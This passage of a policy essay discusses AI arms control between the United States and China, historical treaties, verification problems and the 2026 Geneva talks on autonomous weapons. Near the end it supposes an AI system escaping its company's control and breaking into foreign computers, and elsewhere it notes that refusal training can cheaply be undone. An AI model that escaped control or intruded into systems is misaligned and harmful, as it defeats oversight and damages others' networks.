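Official statements can also be read as either reassuring or threatening. According to Swaine, the 2026 American defence strategy denies any wish to dominate, strangle or humiliate China, but also calls for a strong defensive line off China's coast and a "favorable balance of power". Chinese planners could cite the strategy as evidence of restraint or of containment.

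American companies make reassurance more complicated. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. A pledge that covered only the Pentagon might therefore do little to reassure them.

### Preparing to live with a rival's lead

A government that doubts its rivals' promises can instead make a rival's lead less dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller's plan, AGI Rideout, aims to make the AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down.

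In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with political agreement. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and might work together against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect power grids, computer networks and other essential services. He offers this as an alternative to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals threaten sabotage. In his view, the Cold War stayed cold because each superpower could retaliate after an attack, not because each constantly threatened to strike first.

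AGI Rideout requires less trust than Mazarr's plan, because the United States could protect itself regardless of what China promised. Mazarr's plan adds a promise that either side could secretly break, but a state that believed the promise even slightly would be less likely to mistake a computer failure for sabotage.

Some resilience measures, such as repairing flaws in hospital software or building spare electrical equipment, would worry rivals very little because they do not help a country invade another. But better defences against a rival's drones or missiles might help with an invasion, and continued investment in AI would keep the race going.

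Both plans are also more likely to work if AI improves gradually. Mazarr expects advanced AI to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single advance would give one state complete control. He notes that most reports on Chinese official thinking suggest that officials there also expect gradual progress. If he is wrong and one state gains a large lead within months, others might not have time to build the defences they need.

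### Treaties that limited weapons before their use

An agreement between rivals could reduce the power shift itself. It might be especially useful where each state would pause development if it trusted the other to do the same, as in some race models. But many arms agreements limit only the use of weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but did not stop states from making it. Three other treaties covered stages before use.

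#### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of them, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the five countries stopped building battleships for ten years.

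The treaty had no inspectors. Each country had to report the size of each new ship and the date work on it began, and others could compare these reports with what their naval attachés and spies saw in the shipyards. A battleship took several years to build, so a rival that discovered cheating would have had time to respond. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their 10,000-ton limit, but not by enough to transform the balance of power.

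The fixed ratio also caused resentment. Many Japanese naval planners wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage but got 60. Under Lanchester's square law, the lower ratio would reduce Japan's fighting strength from 49 to 36 per cent of America's, if ships of equal quality fought in one place. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies competed to build those instead. In 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. It then built the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, behind screens that hid it from foreign observers.

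#### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited the development of missile defences as well as their deployment. It allowed each country two missile defence sites, which a later agreement reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. It also banned the development, testing and deployment of missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles.

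American officials took "development" in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to begin with field tests. Satellites could see a test range or a large radar, but neither country could observe experiments inside the other's laboratories. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what it was doing. The treaty required large radars of a certain kind to be near the border, but in 1983 American satellites found one far inland, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet government first claimed that it was for tracking objects in space, but admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty.

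The radar took years to build and was useless while unfinished, so the United States could protest long before the balance changed. Software for a drone swarm would be much harder to regulate this way, because most of its development could happen in simulations. An agreement might still ban large outdoor tests of swarms, which satellites could sometimes detect. Without those tests, each side would be less sure how well its own swarm worked.

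#### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. It does not ban research, and it has no system of inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The deaths made Western governments suspicious, but they could not visit the site to check, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military cause only in 1992.

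Diplomats later spent years negotiating an inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that inspections would not reliably detect cheating and could expose the secrets of its biological defence programme and its drug companies. AI is more like biology than battleships in this respect, because the same laboratories and equipment can serve military and civilian purposes.

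### Why inspectors may see too little or too much

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a study of many technologies, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that two features determine how difficult a weapon is to control by agreement. If its military and civilian forms look alike, inspectors need close access to tell them apart. If the technology is also used widely in a country's economy and armed forces, that access exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Silos for long-range missiles cause neither problem, because they have no civilian use and satellites can count them.

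Inspecting AI to verify an agreement seems to risk revealing either too little or too much. Inspectors who only counted a data centre's chips would learn little about what the chips were being used for. If they examined the models and their instructions, they might learn how to copy the developer's best work or attack a military network.

In the earlier example of a hidden weapons programme, the risk of exposing secrets can prevent a deal. Inspections that raised the chance of detection from 50 to 80 per cent would stop the builder from arming and the observer from attacking. They would be worth 20 dollars to the observer but nothing to the builder, which receives the same 30 dollars a year whether or not it is attacked. The observer could pay the builder to admit inspectors, but no payment would satisfy both sides if the inspections would expose secrets worth more than 20 dollars to the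 builder.

Patell and Guest point out that inspectors would have to establish both that a country's known AI systems lacked dangerous abilities and that it had no secret systems. Even a correct report on a known system might soon be out of date, because anyone with access to the underlying model can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests. Special hardware might enforce limits on what a chip can do without revealing everything else the chip is doing, but developing this hardware could take several years.

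An agreement could instead limit things that are easier to count, such as chips or large data centres. This would restrict how many copies of a model a state could run, but better software would gradually weaken the limit. If the computing power needed for a given task halved every year, a state could do four times as much with the same chips after two years. Governments would have to keep tightening the limit, and would probably disagree about how quickly.

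### The Geneva talks

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. A group of government experts spent three years drafting possible rules. By September 2026 more than 70 states considered the draft a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the experts' final report did not fully reflect their progress but was good enough to start negotiating a treaty.

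The convention's members met in Geneva that November to decide what to do next. A group led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a legally binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number of supporters at 98, although Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as supporting a binding agreement or being open to one. The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. A UN transcript records that Turkey had also opposed using the experts' work as the basis for a binding agreement.

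Because the convention works by consensus, a few objectors could block the majority. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how they weakened the text. Early in the week, most states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on the last night, the draft still included a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and the draft no longer contained them an hour and a half later.

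The final mandate tells the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether the instrument should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward, according to Jurist. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. The mandate keeps the major military powers in the talks, but any one of them can still prevent a treaty.

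### Whether the draft rules reach development

Even a binding version of the draft rules might do little about the power shift. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the expert group produced that December, mainly bans certain uses of autonomous weapons, such as attacks on civilians or attacks whose effects a commander cannot predict and limit. It does reach development in a few places:

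- States must not manufacture or acquire autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures.
- They must take the rules into account when designing and developing weapons.
- They should carry out legal reviews while studying or developing a weapon, and test it in realistic simulations.

The draft would not limit how many lawful weapons a state can build or how capable they can be. It would stop a state from manufacturing a swarm that could not distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it would allow an accurate swarm of any size. It also recommends limits on how many attacks a weapon can make by itself and where it can operate. These limits might reduce a swarm's advantage in war, but a rival could not be sure that the swarm's owner would obey them.

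The experts' September 2026 report has replaced that draft. Løvold calls the report heavily watered down, so it is unlikely to restrict development more than the draft would have. EJIL: Talk! suggests that states might now have to review sensors and other equipment that could contribute to an autonomous attack, because the report defines autonomous weapons so broadly. But a legal review would not stop a state from building equipment that complied with the law.

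Løvold thinks that states which want stronger rules will have to seek them outside the convention. Governments frustrated with the convention did this in 1997, when they agreed a separate treaty that bans developing and producing anti-personnel landmines as well as using them. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and in 2025 five countries bordering Russia began to withdraw from it because they feared a Russian attack. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could discourage many countries from building them, but it would not reduce the gap between the leading powers and might widen the gap between them and everyone else.

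### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have also begun to discuss the subject directly. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security, shortly before President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. After the visit, the American government said that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and would set up a communication channel for incidents. In a less specific statement, China said that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and that AI must remain under human control.

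In 2024 the two governments had already agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither that statement nor the new arrangements include a way to check compliance. Lonergan points out that the 2026 arrangements would not restrain AI development or change the balance of power, and are therefore not arms control. She compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which aimed to reduce misunderstandings. In 1963 the superpowers set up a direct line between their capitals, and in 1972 they agreed rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies.

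A channel for communicating about incidents could be useful if, for example, an American company lost control of an AI system that then broke into Chinese computers. An early warning from Washington might persuade Beijing that the intrusion was not the start of an attack, and technical details could help Chinese engineers stop the system. But the channel would do little to reassure a government that feared what a rival could do with its AI in a few years.

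A communication channel between rival states would work only if both sides used it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.
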